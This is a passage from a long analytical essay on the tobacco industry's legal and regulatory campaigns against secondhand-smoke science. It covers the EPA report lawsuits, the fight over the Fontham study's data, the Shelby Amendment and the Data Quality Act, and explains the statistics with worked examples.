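The second row is rough, because Brownson and Stockwell gave their intervals to one decimal place and the EPA would have adjusted their results before using them. Still, it puts the American evidence of 1992 on the borderline of statistical significance, and a reasonable analyst could have judged it either way. The agency should have shown readers how much the result depended on the cut-off date.

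Huber and colleagues also pointed out that none of the 13 American studies, as originally published, was statistically significant by itself. One would expect that of single studies if the true relative risk is about 1.2. Women with smoking husbands had a higher risk in nine of the studies, a lower risk in three, and the same risk in one.

Confounding was the remaining scientific objection. Huber and colleagues noted that smokers eat fewer foods thought to protect against cancer and that their wives probably share their meals. They added that a poor diet alone may raise the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30%, about as much as the EPA attributed to secondhand smoke. They regarded any relative risk below 2.0, the cut-off Philip Morris wanted, as possibly spurious.

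But a factor that raises risk by 30% can produce a relative risk of 1.19 only if it is far more common in one group than the other. If a fifth of the women married to non-smokers ate badly, about 87% of the women married to smokers would have to do so, because (1 + 0.3 × 0.87) ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 1.19. Several confounders together could have the same effect with smaller differences, so the objection deserved an answer, which Hackshaw, Law and Wald later gave by correcting for diet.

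The revisions that Bero credits with improving the report took at least two years after the 1990 draft, and the Science Advisory Board approved the revised version. Nobody has measured how much of that time was spent answering the industry's comments. The EPA also changed the confidence interval during these revisions, giving the industry one of its best arguments.

### The ruling of July 1998

The companies' strongest argument was that the EPA had not followed the required procedure. The agency had carried out the assessment under the Radon Gas and Indoor Air Quality Research Act of 1986, which required it to set up an advisory group with members from the states, science, industry and public-interest organisations. The EPA consulted its Science Advisory Board instead. An official later called the agency's review the "functional equivalent" of what the law required, according to the Los Angeles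 Times' *Judge Faults EPA Findings on Secondhand Smoke Impact*.

Judge William Osteen disagreed. He reasoned that if Congress had meant the existing board, it would have named it, as it did in the next paragraph of the Act. According to the summary of *Flue-Cured Tobacco Coop. Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* (1998) by ELR, a legal reporting service, he had to ask whether an industry representative on the committee would have changed the outcome before he could choose a remedy, so he examined the scientific objections that such a representative might have raised.

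The judge found evidence that the EPA had "cherry picked" its data, leaving out nearly half of the available studies against its own guidelines. He also found that the agency had publicly committed to a conclusion before the research began and had changed its method to obtain a significant result. He wrote that the EPA had not shown a statistically significant association using its normal method and the studies it chose. The arithmetic above contradicts him, unless by "normal" he meant more than the width of the confidence interval. He concluded that with a proper committee the EPA would "very possibly" have reached different conclusions, and he struck out the first six chapters and the appendices, leaving the two chapters on children's health in place.

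By then the conclusion the judge struck out had more support than in 1992. Hackshaw, Law and Wald had published their pooled estimate. California's environmental agency had completed its own assessment in 1997, covering heart disease and child development as well as cancer. Its staff had also addressed the tobacco industry's criticisms of the federal report. But a court ordinarily judges an agency's decision on the record the agency had at the time, so these later findings did not help the EPA.

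Philip Morris's lawyer, Michael York, called the ruling "very important" and said that the EPA would now have to re-examine the studies and admit that the correlations were "extremely weak". Carol Browner, who ran the agency, called the decision disturbing. Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids said that the 1993 report had enormously boosted state and local smoking restrictions. The Los Angeles Times expected the ruling to encourage opponents of those restrictions and to make it harder for flight attendants to prove in individual suits that smoke had harmed them.

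The ruling did not lift any smoking bans, because the EPA had never imposed one. But opponents of proposed bans could now cite a federal judge instead of a tobacco company's consultant. Smith and her colleagues may be right that the doubt the ruling created delayed laws to protect non-smokers. However, hundreds of American jurisdictions had restricted smoking by 1998, and Myers predicted at the time that the ruling would set the movement back only temporarily.

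### The appeal of 2002

The EPA appealed, and three judges heard the arguments in June 1999 but did not decide until 11 December 2002. Judge Widener's opinion for all three, *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative v. EPA* (2002), vacated Osteen's judgment on grounds unrelated to epidemiology.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, a court can usually review only "final agency action". The Supreme Court treats an action as final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision fixes someone's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. Both sides agreed that the EPA had finished. But the Radon Act allowed the EPA only to do research and publish the findings, and expressly forbade it to regulate. Other agencies and private employers could take the report's advice or ignore it, so the companies' losses came from their choices.

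Widener relied on two cases about reports to the President, one on the census and one on closing military bases. Both reports influenced the President but did not bind him, and the Supreme Court had refused to review either. Widener also feared that a different rule would let people challenge almost any government publication in court. The companies could have challenged the General Services Administration's ban on smoking in government vehicles, which cited the EPA report, but they chose not to.

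The EPA had made the same argument about final action in its first motion, and Osteen had rejected it in July 1994. If he had accepted it, the case would have ended after 13 months, before any judge had ruled on the science. Instead the companies had the benefit of his opinion from 1998 until 2002. Widener expressly left the other questions undecided, so no higher court ruled on Osteen's criticisms.

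Widener was hardly hostile to tobacco. He was a lifelong smoker who grew it on his farm, according to Schachtman Law, and his opinion called the industry's exclusion from the committee "unexplained". The Washington Legal Foundation's *Flue-Cured Tobacco Cooperative Stabilization Corp. v. EPA* records the group's argument that a business should be able to challenge in court an official finding that its product causes cancer. The argument is serious because the EPA had ignored a requirement set by Congress and its report had reduced the companies' sales, yet under Widener's ruling they could not take that complaint to court.

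### Who found passive smoking harmless

While the case was before Osteen, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero collected 106 reviews for *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They recorded each review's conclusion, its quality and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded "not harmful" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
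| With industry ties | 31 | 29 | 29 to 2, or 14.5 |
| Without industry ties | 75 | 10 | 10 to 65, or 0.15 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, and here it is 14.5 ÷ 0.15, or about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for the quality of the reviews, peer review, topic and year, it was 88.4, with a 95% interval of 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two of the reviews by authors with industry ties found harm, and one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio a great deal. Authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other authors to call passive smoking harmless (94% compared with 13%), not 88 times as likely, because an odds ratio compares odds and not proportions.

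Even the low end of the interval is a very strong association, but it does not show the cause. A company can pay a scientist to change her mind, or it can find one who already agrees and pay for her time. In her later chapter on the industry, Bero also notes that across many fields, the methods of sponsored research are not consistently worse than those of other research. A reader who checked only a paper's methods would therefore often miss the sponsor's influence, which may lie in the choice of question or in which results are published.

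### The dissent of Enstrom and Phillips

The most prominent scientific dissent after the lawsuit came from Kabat, who had criticised the 90% interval, and James Enstrom of the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2003 they published a study in the *British Medical Journal* of Californians enrolled by the American Cancer Society in 1959 and followed until 1998. They found no significant link between a spouse's smoking and death from heart disease or lung cancer. For lung cancer among women, the relative risk was 0.99 (0.72 to 1.37).

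The Cancer Society condemned the paper as a "Tobacco Industry Study" before the journal published the full version. The society had paid for the first years of the research, and a University of California programme had supported it in the 1990s. After the programme refused further money, a research centre funded mostly by tobacco companies paid for the rest. Enstrom (2007), in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, points out that the paper disclosed all this, and that only about 3% of the more than 150 letters on the journal's website referred to the data. Richard Smith, the journal's editor, defended his decision to publish, saying it would be "antiscience" to shut out one source of research.

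The Cancer Society did have a scientific objection. It argued that almost everyone in 1959 breathed other people's smoke, so the study could not separate the exposed from the unexposed. Enstrom answers with a 1999 survey in which 61.7% of the never-smoking women whose husbands had never smoked reported no regular exposure at work or in daily life. The survey refutes the claim about almost everyone, but it also means that about 38% of the comparison group had been exposed. If regular exposure raises the risk of lung cancer by 30%, and 90% of smokers' wives had it, the study would show a relative risk of (1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (1 + 0.3 × 0.38), or 1.14. Exposure in the comparison group would then have hidden about half of a real effect, and chance could easily have hidden the rest, since the study's confidence interval reaches 1.37.

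Enstrom also accuses his critics of selective citation, with one good example. In 1997 a paper based on the Cancer Society's second large study reported that women's lung-cancer risk rose with the number of cigarettes their husbands smoked, up to a relative risk of 1.9 for 40 or more a day. That figure combined wives of current and former smokers. In the doctoral dissertation behind the paper, the relative risk for wives of men who still smoked that much was 0.9, and the trend among wives of current smokers was not significant. IARC's 2004 review cited only the rising trend. However, the 0.9 came from two deaths and had an interval of 0.2 to 3.9, so it is very weak evidence of no effect.

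He also complains that the Surgeon General left his study out of the 2006 report. It should have been included, but under the weighting used in the table above, adding his result for women would change the report's pooled estimate for lung cancer only from 1.21 to about 1.20. His interval includes 1.21, so his data do not conflict with the report's estimate. His case is better on heart disease, where the answer depends more on which studies one counts. He and Kabat pooled the American studies that followed people over time and found an increase in deaths of about 5%. Stanton Glantz, one of his fiercest critics, reported 31% after leaving out the two largest studies.

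Carl Phillips, an epidemiologist at the University of Alberta, introduced Enstrom's article in the journal that published it. In his commentary, *Warning*, Phillips (2007) argued that anti-tobacco activists had become a greater danger to honest epidemiology than the industry. Members of his faculty had voted to bar him from taking the grants that supported his research group, and he disclosed that part of this money came from makers of smokeless tobacco. He also wrote that the cigarette industry's worst misconduct was thirty or forty years in the past, although Philip Morris had been running TASSC and promoting its 2.0 threshold only a decade earlier.

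He accepted that the most heavily exposed people face a real risk of disease, and that this risk, together with people's dislike of the smoke, justified banning smoking in indoor public places. He objected to claims about brief or slight exposure, and to estimates that secondhand smoke in public places caused 10% to 60% of heart attacks. Most public health bodies now accept that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer and heart disease in adults, and the pooled estimates for lung cancer have stayed above 1.0 as new studies have come in. It remains harder to settle how large the effect on the heart is and how far it extends to people who breathe only a little smoke.

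### The racketeering judgment of 2006

In 1999 the US government sued the main cigarette companies under the federal racketeering law, which required it to prove a pattern of fraud. The trial in *United States v. Philip Morris* therefore depended on what the companies knew as well as on the health effects of smoke. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She also found that secondhand smoke causes disease in non-smokers, and that the companies had publicly denied the danger while acknowledging it internally.

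Kessler also accepted the testimony of David Burns, a physician who had taken part in the assessment, that the EPA had used a one-tailed 95% interval and not a 90% interval. Schachtman Law objects that the two have the same lower limit, so Burns had only renamed the problem. The objection is correct, but it does not support the claim that changing the interval created the result, because the interval around the EPA's pooled estimate excludes 1.0 with or without the change.

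In 2009, an appeals court upheld the main findings of fraud. The companies began publishing court-ordered statements in 2017, after years of further litigation over the wording. One of the statements is that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer and coronary heart disease in adults who do not smoke.

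## Tobacco companies' pursuit of raw data and the Shelby Amendment

The companies that sued the EPA in 1993 worked from figures that researchers had already published. To reanalyze a study, they needed its raw data, meaning each participant's answers to interviewers before researchers sorted participants into groups or adjusted for diet. Researchers seldom shared raw data, and American law did not require them to. Philip Morris spent years trying to get one set of raw data and meanwhile worked to change the law.

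### The Fontham study

Elizabeth Fontham of Louisiana State University led a federally funded study of lung cancer among non-smoking women in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Houston, New Orleans and Atlanta. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Pursues Secondhand Smoke Data*, her team compared 653 women with the disease to 1,253 healthy women and concluded that secondhand smoke raised the risk by about 30%. The EPA used the study as one of the main pieces of evidence in its 1992 assessment. Barry Davidson, a lawyer for Philip Morris, called it "the No. 1 piece of evidence against us" in lung-cancer suits over secondhand smoke.

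Philip Morris first asked for the data, then went to court, and then turned to Congress, as Borkowski (2007) recounts on a public health blog. The researchers refused to share the data because they had promised the women confidentiality, so Philip Morris and other cigarette makers used subpoenas, which can compel people outside a lawsuit to produce evidence for it. Non-smokers with lung cancer, or their families, were suing the industry in several states, and each suit gave the companies a new reason to demand the data.

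| Place | Holder of the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana, from 1994 | Louisiana State University | Judges refused, and an appeal court agreed with them in 1998 |
| Georgia | Emory University | After two trips to court, the companies got the data on the Atlanta women only |
| Los Angeles, 1998 to 1999 | University of Southern California (USC) | A federal court ordered disclosure, the suit behind the subpoena ended, and Philip Morris won again in another suit |

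The Louisiana judges refused to give Philip Morris the data even though it had not asked for names. State law protected confidential health research, and in 1998 the Louisiana Court of Appeal (*In re Philip Morris, Inc*) adopted a trial judge's warning that blanket subpoenas could discourage people from taking part in studies and scientists from working in whole fields. The trial judge also thought the two sides were equal because the plaintiffs' experts had not seen the data either. But the plaintiffs could rely on the published conclusion, and only the defence needed the data behind it.

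Philip Morris did better in California. Robert Murphy, a former casino worker in Nevada, blamed secondhand smoke for his lung cancer, and his experts planned to rely on the EPA report. The case, *Murphy v. Philip Morris Incorporated*, was in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Johnson accepted that a capable researcher could sometimes identify a woman even after USC had removed her name and address. After a hearing in December 1999, he nevertheless decided that Philip Morris's right to defend itself outweighed the public's interest in keeping the rest of the record secret. USC had to hand over the data without names, workplaces, schools or other identifying details. The company could not try to identify anyone, use the data outside the case, or keep it afterwards.

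After five years, Philip Morris had won access to the data but could not publish a re-analysis or show one to a legislator. It stood to gain more from a new law. *Legislating "sound science"* (Baba, Cook and colleagues, 2005) describes a campaign to obtain confidential research data by statute and re-analyse it by standards the industry had helped to write. Drawing on about 150 industry documents, Baba, Cook and Bero report in a conference summary of the work that Philip Morris used front groups, drafted language for the data-access provision and helped to finance its supporters' election campaigns.

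Borkowski quotes one of the documents, which describes two "best case" outcomes. In the first, Congress would set criteria for epidemiological studies and require researchers to share data, and smoking bans would stop spreading. In the second, Congress would require only data sharing: "We get the Fontham study and prove it does not show any association". The writer had decided what the re-analysis would show before anyone had done it, and Judge Osteen accused the EPA of the same fault.

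### What a re-analysis can change

Patricia Buffler, one of Fontham's colleagues, told the Los Angeles Times that "adjustments can be made to produce conflicting results". To see how, suppose that researchers follow 100,000 non-smoking women for ten years and that secondhand smoke does raise their risk of lung cancer.

| Smoke at home | Women | Lung-cancer deaths | Deaths per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
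| None | 50,000 | 60 | 12 |
| Light | 30,000 | 51 | 17 |
| Heavy | 20,000 | 38 | 19 |

The researchers compare all 50,000 exposed women, among whom there were 89 deaths, with the unexposed women. The relative risk is 17.8 ÷ 12, or 1.48. The formula used for Hirayama's results gives a 95% interval of 1.07 to 2.06, so the result is statistically significant.

A statistician working for a cigarette company then obtains the data. She argues that light exposure doesn't matter, so the comparison group should include every woman with little or no exposure. That group now has 111 deaths among 80,000 women, or 13.9 per 10,000. The relative risk for heavy exposure is 1.37, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.98, so the result is no longer significant. Moving 30,000 lightly exposed women into the comparison group raised its death rate, and leaving only 38 deaths in the exposed group widened the interval.

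She could instead keep the original groups and adjust for another factor. Suppose renting a home has no effect on lung cancer, but families with a smoker rent more often.

| | Unexposed women | Deaths | Exposed women | Deaths | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 10,000 | 12 | 40,000 | 71 | 1.48 |
| Owners | 40,000 | 48 | 10,000 | 18 | 1.50 |

To adjust for renting, she compares renters with renters and owners with owners, then averages the two results, giving more weight to the more precise one. The combined relative risk is 1.49, almost the same as before, because renting does not cause cancer. But the interval widens to 0.99 to 2.24 because each comparison depends on one small group, either the 12 deaths among unexposed renters or the 18 among exposed owners. The adjustment therefore makes the estimate less precise without correcting anything.

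She could now truthfully write that the association was not significant after adjustment for housing, and most readers would conclude that housing explained the deaths. With five such either-or choices, she would have 32 possible analyses and could report whichever suited her client.

The original researchers have the same freedom, which is the best scientific reason for letting outsiders see the data. Fontham's team might have chosen the one grouping that gave a significant result, and readers of the published paper could not tell. The EPA made this kind of choice when it switched to a 90% confidence interval. Analysts on either side can address the problem by showing how the result changes under every reasonable choice. Here the estimate stays between 1.37 and 1.49, whether or not it is statistically significant.

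The industry did regroup data in this way in a study it ran itself, the 16 Cities Study, which measured people's exposure to smoke at home and at work. R. J. Reynolds originated the study as part of an effort to block federal limits on workplace smoking. According to *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, the investigators combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, argue that the same data, properly analysed, indicate that smoke-free policies would halve the total exposure of people who live with smokers. Glantz has campaigned against the industry for years, but the objection to the grouping is easy to check, because an average over both kinds of workplace hides the difference that a smoking ban would make.

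By the late 1990s, even a successful attack on Fontham's study would have had a limited effect on the pooled estimate of risk. Her patients made up about a seventh of the cases that Hackshaw, Law and Wald pooled in 1997. If her study carried the same share of the weight, cutting its relative risk from 1.3 to 1.0 would have lowered their estimate only from 1.24 to about 1.20. In court, however, one prominent study could matter a great deal. Public debate had also shifted in the companies' favour. In 1999 the Los Angeles Times said that researchers typically insist on a doubling of risk before they call a hazard proven, presenting Philip Morris's 2.0 cut-off as ordinary scientific practice.

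### *Forsham v. Harris* and the one-sentence amendment

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. Most publicly funded research takes place in universities, which keep the data. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of physicians wanted the data behind a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. They argued that the government had paid for and supervised the work, could have demanded the data under the grant, and had relied on the results. The Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that Congress had left grant recipients out of the Act and that data became an agency's record only if the agency had obtained it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research* (2013).

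In October 1998 Congress got around that decision with one sentence, which required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to amend Circular A-110, the rules for federal grants, so that "all data produced under an award will be made available to the public" through freedom-of-information procedures. Agencies would have to get the data from the researchers, and it would then be treated like any other agency record. The agencies could charge the requester for the cost.

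Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama had put the sentence into a spending bill of some 4,000 pages. Hornstein (2003), in *Accounting for Science*, found no committee hearing on it, only a few lines in committee reports and some staged exchanges on the Senate floor. In 1999 opponents tried both to postpone it and to repeal it. The House Appropriations Committee rejected the postponement by 35 votes to 22, mostly along party lines. The repeal bill got hearings, but its sponsor, George Brown of California, died the day after they began, and the bill never left committee.

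The Congressional Research Service traces the Shelby Amendment mainly to a dispute over new air-pollution standards, in which Harvard researchers had declined to release their data to industry groups. Philip Morris's papers show that the company worked to get such a law passed and drafted text for it, but they do not show that Shelby acted for the company. The air-pollution dispute gave him a separate reason to act.

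### How the budget office narrowed it

OMB had to turn the sentence into a workable rule, and over three versions it covered much less than "all data".

| Version | Data open to request |
|---|---|
| The amendment, October 1998 | All data produced under a federal award |
| First draft, February 1999 | Data behind published findings that the government used in developing policy or rules |
| Second draft, August 1999 | Research data behind published findings that an agency cited in support of a regulation |
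| Final version, September 1999 | Research data behind published findings that an agency cited in support of an action with the force of law |

From the second draft on, OMB defined "research data" as the recorded facts that scientists need to validate a finding. The definition excluded drafts, preliminary analyses, peer reviews, letters to colleagues, laboratory samples, trade secrets and anything that could identify a participant. The rule also did not cover research done under contract, although agencies often use contracts to buy studies.

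Shelby and two other senators complained to OMB that they had meant the amendment to cover all federally funded data, whether or not it supported a rule. Shelby called the final version narrow but "a good first step". It probably would not have covered the Fontham data, because officials later turned down requests about projects that, like hers, began before the new rule took effect in November 1999. The EPA report that cited her study also had no force of law, as Judge Widener held in 2002.

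### The case for opening the data

The amendment's supporters argued that the public should be able to check research it had paid for and whose resulting regulations it had to live under. Complying with those regulations can cost an industry billions of dollars. Peer reviewers normally judge a paper's methods and reasoning without looking at the raw data.

Withholding raw data does little harm in most research, because another laboratory can repeat the work and check the result. But nobody can quickly repeat a study that follows thousands of people for years, and an agency may have to decide before anyone tries. Outsiders can then check the finding only by examining the original data. The Congressional Research Service makes this point, and scientific bodies have since moved toward sharing data. A 2009 National Academies report recommended that researchers make the data behind published results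 publicly accessible unless they have compelling reasons not to.

More than 9,000 people and groups commented on OMB's first draft, and 55% of them supported it. Supporters included the US Chamber of Commerce, several former officials of OMB's regulatory office, and the National Rifle Association, whose interest had nothing to do with cigarettes. Philip Morris's position was also partly reasonable. A company sued over someone's cancer wants to examine the evidence against it, and Davidson pointed out that the company had offered to do without names, addresses and phone numbers.

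### Privacy, harassment, cost and the exemption for industry

Even with names removed, the date of a rare illness, a city, a marital history and a job may together identify a person, which is why Johnson had to forbid Philip Morris to try to identify anyone in the data. Under a freedom-of-information law, anyone who asks can get the data, and no judge supervises how they use it. OMB's exclusion of identifying information deals with part of the problem, but careful removal may also destroy details needed for re-analysis.

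Scientists also feared harassment, which one researcher in Georgia had already faced. He had found that children aged 3 to 8 recognised R. J. Reynolds's cartoon camel and linked it to cigarettes. The company sought his data under the state's open records law so that it could identify the children and interview them. He refused and came into conflict with the university's administration. Georgia eventually passed a law to protect the children's privacy, but by then he had resigned and given up that line of research.

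Demands for raw data create work for people who did not choose it. *Assuring Access to Data for Chemical Evaluations* (Goldman and Silbergeld, 2012) reports that when the EPA reviewed the toxic chemical dioxin, it found some 2,000 relevant studies and relied mainly on 84. Older data may be on tapes that machines can no longer read, and the scientist who could explain the codes has other work. A fee can pay for copying, but it does not give researchers back the months they spend answering a hostile statistician's questions.

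The most serious objection to the amendment is that it is unfair, because it covers federally funded research but not studies that companies pay for. A manufacturer can demand the data behind a university's finding of harm while withholding the data behind its own finding of safety, as Philip Morris withheld its German laboratory's results. In UCSF's *Unprecedented industry-backed laws limit public safety, study shows* (2005), Bero proposed that any such law should apply to industry's research at least as much as to the government's. The Congressional Research Service expected that extension to raise hard questions about the limits of federal power. But the supporters' best argument, that rules should rest on data the public can examine, applies to any study an agency uses, whoever paid for it.

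Some business groups also opposed the amendment, including the drug makers' and semiconductor makers' associations and the Boston Chamber of Commerce. Opponents warned that it would discourage firms from joining research partnerships with universities and the government.

### The Stirling requests

Philip Morris International sought research data under freedom-of-information law in Scotland, where universities are themselves public authorities. The University of Stirling's Centre for Tobacco Control Research had been studying how cigarette packaging and displays affect teenagers. By 2011 it held about 5,500 confidential interviews with 11- to 16-year-olds, according to Daily Research News Online's *Fiery Reception for Smoking Data Request* (2011). The charity Cancer Research UK paid for the work.

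In September 2009 the law firm Clifford Chance asked the university for all the primary data, questionnaires, interviewers' instructions and sampling details. According to Tobacco Tactics' *FOI*, the university refused and explained why in 60 pages, and the Scottish Information Commissioner rejected the firm's appeal because the firm had not named its client. Philip Morris International then applied in its own name. The university called the request vexatious, meaning that it amounted to harassment.

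In the summer of 2011 the Scottish Information Commissioner ruled twice that Philip Morris International's requests to the University of Stirling were not vexatious. The first ruling concerned a project on plain packaging, and the second, *Decision 142/2011 Philip Morris International and the University of Stirling* (2011), concerned a survey. According to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of court rulings, the commissioner accepted that the packaging request would be a significant burden but thought the university could have asked the company to narrow it. The rulings left the university free to refuse on other grounds, and by September it had done so, citing the cost.

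Accounts differ on what the company obtained. Tobacco Tactics' *Freedom of Information Requests* reports that the industry gained access to research behind new laws, but the press reports from that September describe refusals. The requests also took up much of the university's time and money. One researcher received abusive phone calls at night and suspected an organised campaign, although The Independent's *Philip Morris seeking confidential research* found no evidence that the cigarette companies were directly responsible.

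Stirling's position was difficult because a freedom-of-information law normally takes no account of who is asking. A rule that let universities refuse tobacco companies would also let them refuse awkward journalists. Private bodies can choose who sees their data. Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking organisation, shares its data with researchers who sign an agreement, but not with the tobacco industry, according to *Exposure to tobacco imagery in streaming television* (2026). This protects its researchers from harassment, but it also keeps the data from the critics with the strongest motive to find a mistake.

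British Columbia sued the tobacco companies over the cost of smoking-related disease, and Philip Morris sought the province's health data. In 2018 Canada's Supreme Court unanimously overturned two lower courts and refused the request. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that Justice Russell Brown called the company's concerns about a fair trial "premature" because the case had not reached the point where the documents were needed.

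### How often anyone has used the Shelby route

In the first three years, only two agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the EPA, received requests under the Shelby Amendment. None of the 42 requests met the criteria. Eleven concerned projects that were too old, seven concerned files that officials had already destroyed under their normal schedule, and the rest asked for something other than data or were withdrawn. The *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* by GAO, the audit office of Congress, covered 171 institutions. About six had heard from an agency that a request might be coming.

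Goldman and Silbergeld looked for later cases among 79 petitions sent to the EPA under the Data Quality Act between 2002 and 2012, and found only two that asked for raw data. A group of companies that made or used the chemical perchlorate got data within nine months. Battery recyclers filed the other petition in 2008, asking for data from a lead poisoning study that the EPA had used to set its air standard for lead. The EPA put off the request while the recyclers and others challenged the standard in court. It obtained the data from a Cincinnati hospital under the Shelby Amendment only after a court had upheld the standard and the dispute over access had led to a second lawsuit. The request did not delay the standard, and the data arrived too late to change it.

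One reason for the small numbers is timing, because an agency may allow the public only 30 to 90 days to comment on a proposed rule and has about six weeks just to say whether it will grant a request. Another reason is that researchers now share more data without a legal demand. The route remains open. In February 2026, CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, still carried one agency's procedure for such requests.

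The Congressional Research Service tentatively concluded that neither the benefits nor the harms had been large. The number of requests is good evidence that they have not overwhelmed researchers with paperwork. It is weaker evidence about harassment, because the count leaves out scientists who avoid a subject for fear of a request, and because a single company's demand in Georgia was enough to end one man's research on the subject.

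## The Data Quality Act and the petitions filed under it

The Shelby Amendment let outsiders get the data behind a finding. Two years later, Congress passed the Data Quality Act, which let them dispute the finding itself and almost anything else a federal agency publishes.

### What the law requires

The Data Quality Act is two paragraphs of a spending act. *The Information Quality Act* (Copeland, 2006), a report for Congress that uses the law's other common name, prints them in full. They amount to four instructions.

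1. OMB had to issue guidelines by 30 September 2001 for "ensuring and maximizing the quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that agencies disseminate.
2. Each agency then had a year to issue guidelines of its own.
3. Each agency had to set up a procedure through which "affected persons" could "seek and obtain correction" of information that did not comply with the guidelines.
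4. Each agency had to report to OMB on the complaints it received and how it handled them.

The Data Quality Act does not define quality, objectivity or an affected person. It sets no standard of proof and no deadline for replies to petitions, and it does not mention the courts. Agencies decided who counted as affected, and petitioners have included an Arizona rancher, the American Heart Association and the makers of clothes dryers.

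An affected person can ask an agency to reword, add to or withdraw a document, but cannot use the procedure to ask for a different rule. According to OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000*, a review of the law's first twenty years, the process exists to challenge the technical information beneath a policy, not to debate the policy. That line is hard to draw in practice because agencies mix technical information and policy at every step of the back-and-forth Wagner describes.

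### Jim Tozzi and the two paragraphs

Jo Ann Emerson, a Republican congresswoman from Missouri, sponsored the law. The idea came from James Tozzi, the former budget official whose group had organised the London Principles meeting for Philip Morris. Tozzi left OMB in 1983 and founded several consulting firms and lobbying groups, including the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness. Borkowski quotes a list of his clients that includes the lead, plastics, tyre, car and drug industries, with tobacco the most lucrative. TipSheet's *Public Health Journal Probes Suppression of Science Info* (2005) put his income from Philip Morris at about $65,000 a month.

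The evidence that Tozzi wrote the text is good but informal. Wagner cites a law review article whose author heard this at a dinner for former heads of OMB's regulatory office. Tozzi has not hidden his part, and later said, "There's no doubt that we were funded by industry," according to Sharfstein (2026), a former deputy head of the Food and Drug Administration. The evidence for Philip Morris's role is firmer. Baba and colleagues found in the company's own papers that Tozzi had worked closely with it on both this law and the Shelby Amendment.

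OMB did not want the law. A House committee had urged OMB in 1998 to write rules on data quality, and in April 2000 the head of OMB's regulatory office told Emerson that he was not convinced they would add much. He wrote that agencies already had ways to handle complaints, and that new requirements could use up resources and make quality worse. In December 2000 Emerson's provision became section 515 of a spending act of more than 700 pages. It had received no hearing, debate or committee report, and most members of Congress probably did not know it was there.

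Wagner finds it ironic that supporters of the Data Quality Act wanted regulators to prove their case to a high standard, but never had to show that agencies often relied on unsound studies or that a petition process would help. She argues that no good evidence existed for either claim. Congress passed the Act without a hearing, which would at least have obliged someone to look for such evidence.

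### The budget office's guidelines of 2002

Congress had not defined the law's terms, so OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) settled most of what the law means. "Information" covers any statement of facts or data in any form, including web pages, but not opinions that an agency labels as such. "Dissemination" means that the agency distributes the information or sponsors its distribution. The law therefore does not cover a university scientist who publishes a federally funded study, but once an agency cites her work in support of a proposed rule, anyone affected can challenge the study.

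OMB applied stricter requirements to "influential" information, which has "a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or important private sector decisions". An influential analysis must be reproducible, meaning that a qualified outsider who applied the same methods to the same data would get a similar result. For example, the EPA's pooled relative risk of 1.19 for secondhand smoke would be reproducible if another analyst got about 1.19 from the same 11 studies, adjustments and weights, with no need for a new study.

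Some commenters wanted OMB to require that other research confirm a result before an agency could use it. OMB refused because an agency's analysis of a new rule is often the only one available. It also did not require agencies to make all original data reproducible, noting that repeating a failed drug trial might be unethical and that nobody could recreate the radiation exposures at Chernobyl. When privacy or trade secrets prevent an agency from releasing data, it must test whether its result holds under other methods of analysis and publish the sources, methods and assumptions it used. As an example of checking results while protecting privacy, OMB cited outsiders' re-analysis of two air-pollution studies, in which the outsiders were bound by the original researchers' promises of confidentiality.

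OMB thought the main benefit of openness was letting the public see how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. That matters for assessments like the EPA's in 1992, whose result depended heavily on the cut-off date for studies.

OMB lets an agency presume that peer-reviewed work is objective, but a petitioner can overturn the presumption with "a persuasive showing". For influential information, OMB considered a journal's review insufficient by itself. It cited an environmental health study that a scientist had falsified and the journal *Science* had published. The example is fair, though reviewers who never see raw data would be unlikely to catch a careful fraud under any procedure.

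The guidelines rest on the principle that more important information should meet a higher standard. Weighing false alarms against missed harms supports only part of this principle. If both become ten times as serious, C and H both grow tenfold, and the probability at which a regulator should act, C/(C + H), stays the same. High stakes justify spending more on checking the evidence, because a mistake does more damage, but they do not alone justify demanding a higher probability of harm. The guidelines' reproducibility requirement is a demand for checking, so on this point they are sounder than Philip Morris's relative risk threshold of 2.0, and a study that finds a relative risk of 1.2 can satisfy them.

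The petitioner carries the burden of proof, as John Graham, who ran OMB's regulatory office, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Ensuring the Quality of Data Disseminated by the Federal Government* (2003). Agencies may reject claims made in bad faith and have to make only the corrections they consider appropriate. A petitioner who loses can appeal within the agency, to someone outside the office that published the information.

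### Atrazine and the missing test

Atrazine is one of the most widely used weedkillers in the United States, mainly on maize. In 2002 the biologist Tyrone Hayes reported that male frogs raised in water with 0.1 parts per billion of atrazine, a thirtieth of the legal limit for drinking water, developed abnormal sex organs. The EPA was then deciding whether to renew the chemical's approval, and its draft assessment discussed atrazine's effect on hormones.

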